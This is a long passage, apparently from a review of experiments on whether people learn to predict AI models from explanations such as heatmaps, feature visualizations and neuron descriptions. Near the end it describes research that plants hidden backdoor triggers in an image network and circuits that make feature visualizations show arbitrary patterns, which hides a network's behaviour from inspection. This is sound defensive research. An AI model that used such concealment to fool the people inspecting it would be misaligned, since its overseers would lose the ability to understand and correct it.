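Some studies report much higher scores because people can see the explanation while they answer. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) used a model that forecasts monthly sales for stores of the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize. Its method, MC-BRP, explains why a forecast was far off by listing the five most important inputs and the range in which each would have led to a reasonable forecast. In one example, a store's advertising costs were 18,161, above the range of 8,290 to 15,322, and the other four inputs were also too high.

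Forty-four people saw such tables and answered three questions. For two questions, they judged whether a forecast would be far off, and 84.1% were right each time. For the third, they said how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast, and 75% were right. The average across the three questions was 81.1%.

This result measures something different from the other experiments, so it doesn't conflict with their failures. People could answer by checking whether the inputs fell inside the ranges, and nobody had to answer without the table. There was also no baseline, because a control group of 31 people did not get these questions. Trial users had found the questions confusing without the explanations.

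The score also doesn't mean that people could spot bad forecasts in ordinary use. The method needs the actual sales figures to calculate the ranges, so it works only in hindsight. Inputs outside the ranges are also a weak sign of error. All five inputs were out of range for 48% of the forecasts that were far off and for 24% of the reasonable ones. Only 4% of all forecasts were far off, so a forecast with all five inputs out of range would be far off about 8% of the time (0.04 × 0.48 ÷ (0.04 × 0.48 + 0.96 × 0.24)).

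Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case of an explanation that gives away the output. It highlights the opening words of a review if the output is positive and the next few words if it is negative. Anyone who worked out this code could predict every output from the highlights without knowing why the model produced it. The researchers used neural networks as the students and hid the highlights during the test. A network trained on 1,000 reviews with the code matched the model 83% of the time, compared with 92% for one trained without explanations.

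Tests with the explanation in view are still useful, because people who use an AI system at work can often see one. These tests measure how well the explanation works as a tool, while tests without it measure what people have learned. In the hotel-review experiment, people who could see the linear model's weights managed to change its output on 37% of reviews, compared with 8% for the control group. Once the weights were removed, they managed it on 16% of reviews and the control group on 15%.

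In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) compared three groups of people with machine learning experience. One group saw heatmaps only during training, one saw them throughout, and one never saw any. In one task, participants mostly had to judge which of two models was more likely to be right about an image. One model detected trains and buses, while the other had learned from mislabeled images and responded to cars.

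Without heatmaps, people were right 67.8% of the time. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, they scored 80.0% if they saw them only in training, but 48.9% if they saw them throughout. Grad-CAM heatmaps made almost no difference in either case. An "oracle" heatmap was designed to follow simple rules and nearly give away the answer, but people who saw it throughout still scored only 75.6%, so some may not have noticed the pattern. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of these scores differed significantly from the score without heatmaps. The margins of error suggest that each group had only about six people, which is too few to show whether heatmaps help.

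The participants' written comments suggest why it might matter when people see heatmaps. Of those who saw them only in training, 39% said they had compared new images with similar examples. Only 6% of those who saw them throughout said this, and some in that group had simply tried to interpret each heatmap. In the other task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output. Five out of six people without heatmaps noted that blurring did not change the output when the model had found no train or bus, but only one in eight of those with real heatmaps did. The heatmaps may have distracted people from this simple pattern.

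### Why so many experiments found no gain

Some of the experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect. Hase and Bansal's estimates for film reviews have margins of error of 9 to 13 points, so their experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points. Each group in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment had about ten people. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, since the hotel-review experiment was large enough for its results to make big gains unlikely.

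People may also have seen too few examples. Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network on 600 film reviews, more than most people would study. It predicted the human labels 81.5% of the time when people had marked the important passages in the reviews, compared with 75.5% without the marks. But Colin and colleagues' participants scored 78% on the huskies after only five examples with Grad-CAM, compared with 56% without heatmaps. The number of examples people need seems to depend on what they have to learn.

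Better-chosen examples might also help. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) taught people to predict a network that distinguished two similar Japanese characters. Over five rounds, software found the type of case each person predicted worst, such as false alarms, and showed them an explanation of cases of that type. Scores rose above the baseline. When the explanations used prototypes, or a mixture of prototypes and heatmaps, scores rose more than when the software chose at random, though results varied widely between people. The explanations may not have caused the rise above the baseline, because people had seen only one example of each character when the baseline was measured, every explanation included three more, and no group saw the extra examples alone.

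Weak motivation is a less likely cause. Hase and Bansal paid screened students $15 an hour to take part in person and found no reliable gain on film reviews, while Colin and colleagues paid online workers $1.40 for a five-to-eight-minute session and found a large gain on the huskies. Participants in the hotel-review experiment also attended to the highlights, making roughly half of their first edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

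Some explanations probably contained little to learn. Pruthi and colleagues had seven methods each pick the most important 10% of words in the same film reviews. LIME's choices overlapped with the other methods' choices by only 11% to 16%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. LIME's highlights also barely helped the neural networks that the researchers trained to predict the model. Attention highlights consistently helped those networks but did not help people, so an explanation can contain useful information that people fail to learn.

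The remaining possibility is that the models were too complicated to summarize. The number of things a person has to weigh matters here, rather than the model's internal complexity. The linear hotel-review model only adds up weights, but it has one for every word. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes an earlier experiment in which people could predict a linear model of property prices that used two variables, but not one that used eight. The husky network was far more complicated internally than either, yet people could predict it fairly well once they noticed the snow.

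In most of the experiments, people learned when the explanations revealed a short rule they could remember and recognize in new cases, and learned little when the output depended on many small influences. In nearly all of them, people had to predict which of two outputs a model from 2023 or earlier would give. A current language model can write whole paragraphs, so there is much more to predict, but it can also state a rule in plain words, which a heatmap can't.

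## How accurate must an explanation be for people to learn from it?

An explanation has to be at least roughly correct before it can teach people how a model behaves. It is hard to measure how correct it must be, because nobody knows for certain what drove a real network's decision or can make an explanation of it exactly 85% or 70% correct. Baer and colleagues could set the accuracy exactly because they invented both the curves in their study and the AI that supposedly classified them. On average, people who saw fully correct heatmaps learned to predict the AI moderately well, while people whose heatmaps were 70% correct learned almost nothing.

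### Moving the highlight

Each of the 200 participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Each participant's heatmaps stayed at one of four levels of correctness (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%) throughout. The percentage is the share of the highlight that covered the true cue, the peak or valley that determined the class.

The cue covered 30 points of a 200-point curve. To make a heatmap less correct, the researchers shifted the highlight left or right, choosing the direction at random, and kept its width and general appearance the same. The highlight was off by 4.5 points when the heatmap was 85% correct (0.15 × 30), 9 points at 70%, and 13.5 points at 55%.

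Suppose a symmetrical peak runs from point 100 to point 130, with its top at 115. A highlight 13.5 points too far to the right runs from 113.5 to 143.5. It begins just before the top, so a person who looks only at the highlight sees the line fall and then wander at random. A highlight 13.5 points too far to the left runs from 86.5 to 116.5, so the person sees the line wander and then climb. A valley reverses this, so the person sees a climb if the highlight is too far right and a fall if it is too far left.

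A falling line inside the highlight is therefore as likely to come from a peak as from a valley. Participants who try either the rule "falling means Class A" or the rule "rising means Class A" learn from the feedback that they were right about half the time.

Even participants who think of the right rule may drop it. The wiggles came from a random walk with steps of 0.15, which typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 steps (0.15 × √30). The cue was only 1 unit high, so the misplaced part of the highlight can contain a bump nearly as big as the cue. Participants who judge by that bump will often answer incorrectly and may conclude that their rule is wrong. Suppose the right rule, applied to misplaced highlights, works 60% of the time. It would succeed on 12 of the 20 practice trials on average, but a useless rule would succeed on 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so 20 trials are too few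 to tell the two apart.

Part of the cue remains even at 55%, where the top of the peak is just inside the highlight and the rest is right next to it. Someone who knew what to look for could probably find it, but a beginner has to discover the rule and the heatmap's error at the same time. At 85%, the top is 10.5 points inside the edge, and most of the peak is still in view.

### Accuracy at each level

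These are the results for the 20 predictions without feedback, together with the number of people who could name the right cue afterwards:

| Correctness of the heatmap | Highlight out of place by | Average accuracy | Named the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 4.5 points | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 9 points | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 13.5 points | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

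The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues considered a loss of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 trials, large enough to matter, and they could neither confirm a loss nor rule out one that large. The loss from 85% to 70% was statistically significant. There was hardly any change from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

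They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which a heatmap stops being useful. But people's accuracy may instead have declined steadily until it approached the 50% that guessing gives. It fell by similar amounts in the first two steps (6.6 and 8.1 percentage points), and with 70% heatmaps people were already close to guessing. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but in either case a highlight that was 9 points off taught people very little.

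Individual scores also varied in a way the averages don't show. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which someone guessing would do about six times in a thousand. Most of the others stayed near chance. If the other 28 averaged 50%, the 23 must have averaged about 92%, so very few people scored near the group's average of 69%. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The standard deviation of scores in the 55% group was 12.5 percentage points, close to the 11.2 that guessing would produce. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

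The practice trials show the same pattern. Only the group with fully correct heatmaps had a running average reliably above chance, from the seventh trial on. The 85% group's average had risen slightly by the end, and the group scored 62.5% in the test, so some of its members had learned something. A running average responds slowly to learning because it includes all the early guesses. It also makes learning look gradual when a few people may have suddenly understood the rule.

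### What people thought they had learned

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps mentioned local peaks or valleys. Twelve of those 14 had predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers correctly, so people who could state the rule could usually apply it. But 11 others also reached 80% without stating the rule. Nine of them described a wrong pattern, and two reported no pattern. They may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to describe them, because the shapes are hard to put into a sentence or two.

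Many wrong answers named some other property of the curve, such as its overall trend. When the highlight was misplaced, such an answer could accurately describe what the person saw, since half a peak looks like a trend. Another 23 people, across all four groups, wrote only about the heatmap, for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realized they had to examine the curve underneath. Six of them had fully correct heatmaps, so a better heatmap wouldn't have helped them, but a sentence of instruction might have.

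Participants also rated how well they understood the AI and how good the explanations were. When the heatmaps were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict the AI somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). At lower levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly near zero. Hardly anyone in the 55% group could predict the AI, yet 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. A developer who used such ratings to judge whether an explanation was good enough would therefore learn least from them when the explanation was bad.

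Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they can't tell whether the poor heatmaps were merely uninformative or drew people's attention away from the cue. Their "AI" was also always right and followed one simple rule, and practice lasted only 20 trials. People might learn to correct for a flawed heatmap with more practice, especially if its errors were consistent. For example, if the highlight were always 13.5 points too far to the right, a person could learn to look to its left. The researchers tested only heatmaps on curves and made them wrong in only one way. Real attribution methods may scatter their highlights or favor certain parts of the input, so the same loss of overlap might have a different effect.

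### Explanations that get the subject wrong

Other researchers have compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, mostly by measuring how well people do a task with an AI's help, not how well they predict the AI. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023; XAI means explainable AI), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues had 136 people identify birds in photographs. Participants named each species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six of the 12 birds, and half of the explanations were wrong for both its correct and its incorrect answers.

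Some participants got a sentence about the bird's appearance, which the researchers counted as wrong if it didn't fit a bird guide's description of the species the AI had named. Others got the three photographs most similar to the bird, as measured by the network's features. The researchers counted these explanations as wrong if at least two of the photographs showed a different species from the AI's answer.

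People who knew little about birds were right 49.3% of the time with correct example photographs and 36.7% with wrong ones. The difference was smaller with sentences (48.8% and 42.9%). When these non-experts' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often with wrong photographs than with correct ones. Wrong sentences had almost no effect on how often they switched, perhaps because a beginner can see that three photographs don't match but doesn't know what color a warbler's head should be.

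Correct explanations hurt experienced birders' accuracy when the AI was wrong. If they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then disagreed, they kept their answer 57% of the time when the example photographs were wrong, but 29% of the time when the photographs correctly showed the species the AI had named. Three matching photographs made the AI's mistake look convincing. Wrong photographs often revealed the mistake, and in about 60% of these cases they matched the bird the person was trying to identify. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares text explanations with heatmaps, reports the same problem. Correct explanations led people to agree with the AI when it was wrong, though explanations full of errors hurt their performance when it was right.

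"Correct" means something different here than in the experiment with curves. Morrison and colleagues judged explanations by whether they fitted the species the AI had named, not by whether they showed what drove the network's decision. Because the photographs were selected using the network's own features, a set that counted as wrong may have accurately shown that the network was confused. The two meanings coincide in Baer and colleagues' experiment because their AI was always right. In practice, a network may have learned to recognize a bird by its background, and an explanation that reveals this describes the network correctly but doesn't help people learn about birds.

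A misplaced heatmap may do less harm when people already know what they are looking for. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people used an AI to help them look for faults, with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps' effect depended strongly on whether they and the AI were accurate. Misplaced heatmaps seemed to slow people down by about 133 milliseconds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

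### Do wrong explanations leave lasting damage?

People who use an AI system may learn about the subject from its explanations, so a wrong explanation could harm them even after they stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who learned to distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Participants classified six pictures of buildings on their own, then 12 in one of four groups, and finally six more on their own. One group had no AI, another saw only the AI's answers, and two saw the answers with explanations written by GPT-4o, which were correct for one group and wrong for the other. The AI's answers were always right. The wrong explanations pointed to features visible in the picture but gave reasons that belonged to a different style.

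While the AI was available, people with correct explanations got 92.5% right and people with wrong ones got 86.0%, a significant difference. In the last round, without the AI, the scores were:

- 72.5% for the group that had seen correct explanations
- 65.4% for the group that had seen only answers
- 63.3% for the group that had seen wrong explanations
- 51.3% for the group that had never had an AI

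The results of Spitzer and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that wrong explanations impair people's later ability to do the task, though Baer and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of this. In the last round, the difference between the group given correct explanations and the group given wrong ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and much of it was there from the start. The group with correct explanations improved by 13.7 percentage points from the first round to the last, and the group with wrong ones improved by 11.2. Subtracting these gains from the final scores shows that the first group was almost 7 points ahead before it saw any AI advice.

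The researchers also point out that when the AI was withdrawn, people who had seen wrong explanations lost more accuracy than the control group did between the same two rounds. People who had seen only the AI's answers lost nearly the same amount as those given wrong explanations. The AI had always been right, so anyone who had simply followed it would do worse without it.

The descriptions people wrote of the three styles at the end are better evidence of harm. A language model graded them, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than people who had seen only answers (62.4%). They also scored lower than people who had seen correct explanations (60.0%), but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants could open an accurate description of each style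 while they worked with the AI, which may have protected them from the wrong explanations. They spent only about 15 minutes on the whole study, so it can't show what months of wrong explanations would do.

People seem able to learn to classify buildings from right answers alone, even when the reasons given are wrong. This wouldn't have worked for the people who saw misplaced highlights on curves. They also got right answers during practice, but without an accurate highlight they had no good way to find the part of the curve that mattered.

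Bad explanations mislead people in some cases but not in others. In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people correct advice on logic puzzles, along with misleading explanations. The explanations influenced some participants so much that they didn't check the advice and could end up with a wrong answer even though the advice was right. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether a song had been a winner or a loser at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them explanations that sounded plausible but had little to do with the AI's prediction. People mostly went with their own intuition, and those who saw the bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those who saw none. Most people have opinions about songs, which may have made these explanations easier to dismiss.

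### How correct are real heatmaps?

Nobody can say whether the explanation methods people actually use are closer to 100% or to 55% on Baer and colleagues' scale, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how correct an explanation is when the true reason for a decision is unknown.

Real methods are probably not close to 100% accurate, because they often disagree with one another. If two methods highlight different parts of an input as the most important for the same decision, they can't both be fully correct, unless they measure different kinds of importance. LIME, for example, picked almost entirely different words from other methods when Pruthi and colleagues applied them to the same film reviews. Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), which Baer and colleagues cite, is about such conflicts.

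Some heatmaps also fail sanity checks. One such check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what the network learned. A heatmap that shows what the network learned should then change completely. If it looks much the same, it was probably showing something about the picture, such as its outlines, and not about the network. Baer and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) as evidence that heatmaps do not always reflect the model they are meant to explain. A method that passes such a check may still be wrong about particular decisions.

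Correctness scores have problems too. The usual test removes the highest-ranked parts of the input, but its results depend on the removal method and on which class the model predicted. They also partly reflect other qualities, such as how compact the explanation is. The alternative is to train a network on artificial data with a cue in a known place and measure how much of the heatmap covers it. This is closer to what Baer and colleagues did, but a real network may have learned to use some other part of the data, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would get a low score. The two approaches sometimes give conflicting results for the same heatmap, and a score of 0.85 from a removal test doesn't mean that the highlight is 15% out of place.

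Researchers have also tested whether methods with better scores help people more, and the results resemble those of Colin and colleagues, who found no clear link. According to Baer and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between such scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. People often succeeded even when the heatmap marked the wrong place, probably because they could recognize the object themselves. In 2026, Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using computed scores, people's ratings and people's test performance, and found that the best method depended on which kind of evaluation they used. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of correctness, because real methods also differ in how cluttered and complex their heatmaps look. The differences in correctness may also have been too small to matter. Even with carefully controlled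 heatmaps and about 50 people per group, Baer could not tell whether a drop in correctness from 100% to 85% made a difference.

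## Can people learn what a single unit of an image network responds to?

It is hard to prove that a heatmap is right, but software can calculate how strongly any image activates a single unit. Researchers can therefore ask people which of two images activates a unit more, and check every answer. With good example photographs, people in the main experiment were right about nine times in ten, and non-experts did as well as people who knew neural networks. Participants did much worse when judging which part of an image a unit depended on. It is less clear whether practice helps, because the experiments gave people only a few tries at any one unit.

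### How software makes a feature visualization

Most of these experiments use InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues studied. A unit in this network applies the same weights at every position in an image, which produces a grid of activations. Researchers usually average the grid into one number, a(x), for each image x.

To make a feature visualization, software starts with random noise. It calculates how a(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises a(x):

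new x = x + η∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x), the gradient, is the list of those rates of change, and η sets the step size. The software repeats the step until the activation is very high.

Without added rules, this procedure produces images that look like noise. Researchers add rules that favor smoother or more natural-looking images, and another rule if they want several different images for the same unit. These rules make the images readable, but some of what a person sees comes from the rules rather than the network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a different restriction in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks*. Their method, MACO, breaks the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It keeps the strength of each pattern fixed at a level typical of photographs and adjusts only how the patterns line up.

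Feature visualizations also push units far beyond their normal range. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that the synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When they stopped the image generation early, at the activation level photographs reach, the images were pale and showed hardly anything recognizable.

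### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested whether these images help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references were either synthetic images or photographs, and some trials had no references.

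Ten people who knew this type of network judged 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as references and 92% with photographs, but close to chance without references. With photographs, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt surer of their correct answers. The photographs were originally meant as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

A second experiment compared 10 such experts with 13 non-experts and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.44). The researchers had told the non-experts only that a computer program had "favorite images" and that they should find another. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for experts, but matching pictures evidently doesn't require knowing how a network works.

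How the reference images were presented mattered more. With a single strongly activating image, people scored 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine images from each extreme of activation, they scored 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. A unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a dog on grass could be responding to the dog, the fur or the grass, and more examples rule some of these out.

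People can also find the answer from the images that activate a unit least. Some participants said they first looked for the photograph that resembled those images and then chose the other one. This strategy works even if a person has no idea what activates the unit.

The two photographs on each trial also differed about as much as possible in how strongly they activated the unit. The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and took one from the bottom 20 and the other from the top 110, because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. Nearly all the images a network processes fall between these extremes, and a score of 92% doesn't show that people could rank those.

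Some units were hard even under these conditions, because their references had little in common or the relevant feature was as small as an eye. For one unit, only four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. For another, the pattern was reversed. Units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones. Borowski and colleagues say that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not tell how participants had done it.

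### Did people improve?

Participants were told the right answer after every trial, as were the Czech readers in the feedback group. Most said they had changed their strategy during the experiment, and the non-experts in particular said feedback had taught them new strategies. But the paper doesn't include a learning curve to compare with these reports.

The first experiment gives some indirect evidence about learning, because participants repeated six trials for each kind of reference at the end. Accuracy rose slightly with photographs, fell slightly with synthetic images and rose most without references. The gain without references was probably due to memory, since participants had already seen the answers and many remembered the trials.

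With the same display of nine images from each extreme, accuracy with synthetic images was 82% in the first experiment and 72% in the second. People in the second experiment had more trials with synthetic images (80 instead of 45), though these were spread across four layouts. More practice therefore didn't guarantee a higher score, and the choice of units may have mattered more.

Participants in the second experiment also rated, before and after the main task, how well synthetic images explained photographs for three units. The ratings rose slightly on average, but the rise was significant for only one unit. People may have become more comfortable with the images without getting better at reading them.

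The design makes it hard to learn a particular unit because each trial showed a different unit from the one before. A participant who had just worked out that one unit responded to stripes had to start again with the next. Participants could get better at comparing sets of pictures, but had little chance to refine their idea of what a given unit detects. MACO's human test gave its 191 participants six practice trials with feedback, which is also too few to trace much learning.

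### Covering part of the picture

A person can match a photograph of a dog to nine other photographs of dogs without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole head. Photographs nearly always show a dog's eyes together with its face, so supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic images should settle such questions.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with a form of counterfactual simulation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square, 40% as wide as the image, over a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

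The researchers collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 online workers, and two of them also took the test themselves as experts. The main results come from the 250 workers who passed all the checks on attention and effort, 50 for each kind of reference:

| References shown | Accuracy of online workers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the important part | 66–67% |

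All the references helped significantly, and none helped more than the others. A gain of seven percentage points is only about one more right answer in the 18 main trials. The result for the blurred photographs is especially discouraging, because those photographs showed people which part of each reference mattered most.

People could also beat chance without knowing anything about the unit. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%, and so would someone who always chose the copy whose square hid the plainer area. This explains why workers without references reached 60%, and it means the references are needed to explain only a small part of the score.

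The two experts, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the workers. They had also gone through the same images several times with different references, so familiarity may explain some of this lead. Before the main trials, the workers had to get four easy practice trials right in a row, with feedback and up to five attempts. They got no feedback after that, so the experiment tested what people could do after a short introduction, not what longer training might achieve.

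The two experiments show that reference images give people a good idea of what activates a unit, but a much weaker idea of which part of a new picture is responsible. Colin and colleagues' fox task had the reverse problem, because heatmaps marked a place but didn't show what mattered there. The square was a crude tool because it could cover several things at once, and for some images the two copies differed little in how much they activated the unit. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

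Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier two-photograph experiment online with 260 workers. Photographs again beat synthetic images, by 84% to 65%, so the move from the laboratory to the internet can't explain why photographs lost their advantage in the covering task.

### Newer networks and automatic judges

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and later networks are far larger and more accurate. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks in a large experiment with human participants. Neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to interpret. The most recent networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones, so people who have learned to read InceptionV1's units can't assume a newer network will be easier.

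Such experiments need thousands of human judgments, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt et al., 2023) used software to measure how similar a unit's most activating images look to one another. The researchers checked this measure against a large collection of human judgments, then used it to search for combinations of units. They found some that were easier to interpret than single units.

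A similarity measure can sort thousands of units quickly, but it has the same weakness as the matching task. Nine photographs of the same breed of dog look very similar but don't show which part of the dog the unit responds to. The measure could also give a low score to a unit whose images share something abstract that a person would notice only after some thought.

### Pictures that can mislead

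Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that a feature visualization may be unrelated to how a unit responds to ordinary images. They added small circuits to a network that made the visualizations show whatever pattern they chose, without changing the network's behavior on photographs. This is possible because synthetic images look so different from photographs that a network can distinguish the two and process them separately.

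The researchers also found that ordinary networks, not only rigged ones, process feature visualizations very differently from photographs. They supported this with a mathematical argument. Unless one assumes a good deal about how the network is built, one can learn almost nothing about a unit's response to other inputs from the input that activates it most, just as one can't learn what the rest of a country looks like from its highest point.

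This is consistent with people scoring 82% with synthetic images. The human experiments used networks that nobody had tampered with, and an average over dozens of units can be well above chance even if the images for some units are useless. The score therefore shows that synthetic images are often informative, but a person can't tell whether a particular image is.

Looking at units is supposed to help people find flaws in a network, and researchers can plant flaws so that they know the right answers. Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 hidden triggers in an image network for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. When a trigger such as a particular small patch appeared in an image, the network gave an output the researchers had chosen. They tested whether tools helped people identify the triggers. Sixteen heatmap methods often failed to reveal a trigger even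 when applied to images that contained it. Methods that generate images don't need such examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the flaw looks like. Planted flaws would also make good training material, because learners could check every guess.

### The cat and car unit, six years later

Experiments can show whether people can predict a unit's activation, but researchers also want to say what the unit stands for. The best-known case where they could not name a single meaning is the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars. Many researchers took such units as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting unrelated features share them. If they are right, a person who studies one unit at a time will often find no single meaning, however skilled they are.

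Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that made this unit famous, now disagrees. On October 15, 2026, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* through Goodfire, an interpretability company. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking for the first time what they might have in common. He saw the answer almost at once: "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron." A cat's face narrows toward the chin, and a car seen from the front at an angle has a similar outline.

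One of the most experienced readers of units in the field had looked at the same images for years without seeing the pattern. He had a plausible description, and nothing in the images forced him to give it up. He now recommends describing a unit without using groups of nouns, which rules out "cats and cars" as an answer. That would be easy to teach, but one researcher's success doesn't show that it would work for others.

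People can also easily invent a description that fits two things after seeing both. "V-shaped" is useful only if it predicts the unit's response to other images, and some evidence suggests that it does. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

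An earlier attempt of this kind had failed. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers could test whether such a unit detects something like "sleekness" by generating many images that strongly activate it and looking for other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers who ran experiments like this found only cats and cars. "Sleek" may have been the wrong word. It is also possible that pool tables and flames activate the unit, but too weakly to appear among the strongest images. In that case, "V-shaped" would describe the unit's general tendency and "cats and cars" its strongest responses. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the unit does detect cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

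The two-photograph test could help settle this. One group would get the description "V-shaped", another would get "cats and cars", and both would predict the unit's response to new images. The new images should include rounded cars, pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars, and images that activate the unit only moderately. The better description should lead to more accurate predictions, even from people who have never seen the original grid.

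### How many units are legible?

Cammarata claims more broadly that most units have one central meaning. He thinks that when a unit seems to respond to a mixture of things, the cause is usually what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things during training. One unit in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

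Sometimes most readers would miss the connection however much they practiced looking at the raw text. Another language-model unit responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

His estimates for language models are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Working with newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still not understood.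 He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

With a random sample of 500, the 70% would have a margin of error of only about four points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. A reader who accepts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one meaning with a branch will count many more legible neurons than a reader who calls them two. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and the lower one dates from when the tools were much weaker. Counting the two poles separately could also raise the share, because a neuron with a different meaning at each end would count as two clean poles.

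Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and says the counts from language models are preliminary.

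Nanda also objects that a person may correctly describe what activates a unit and still not know what the network uses it for, because units act in combination. This objection would apply even if every count were right. In his example, which Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks, and someone who had learned both labels would have no reason to suspect it.

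## What skill does it take to read the internals of a language model?

Because the units of a language model act in combination, researchers have built tools that summarize thousands of activations at once. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that trained researchers had to interpret the outputs of its earlier tools carefully, and it presented a new tool whose output is in plain English. With tools like this, people don't have to name what a pattern stands for, but they still have to decide where in the model to look and which sentences to believe. The evidence so far suggests that both decisions take expertise.

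### Features and the graphs that connect them

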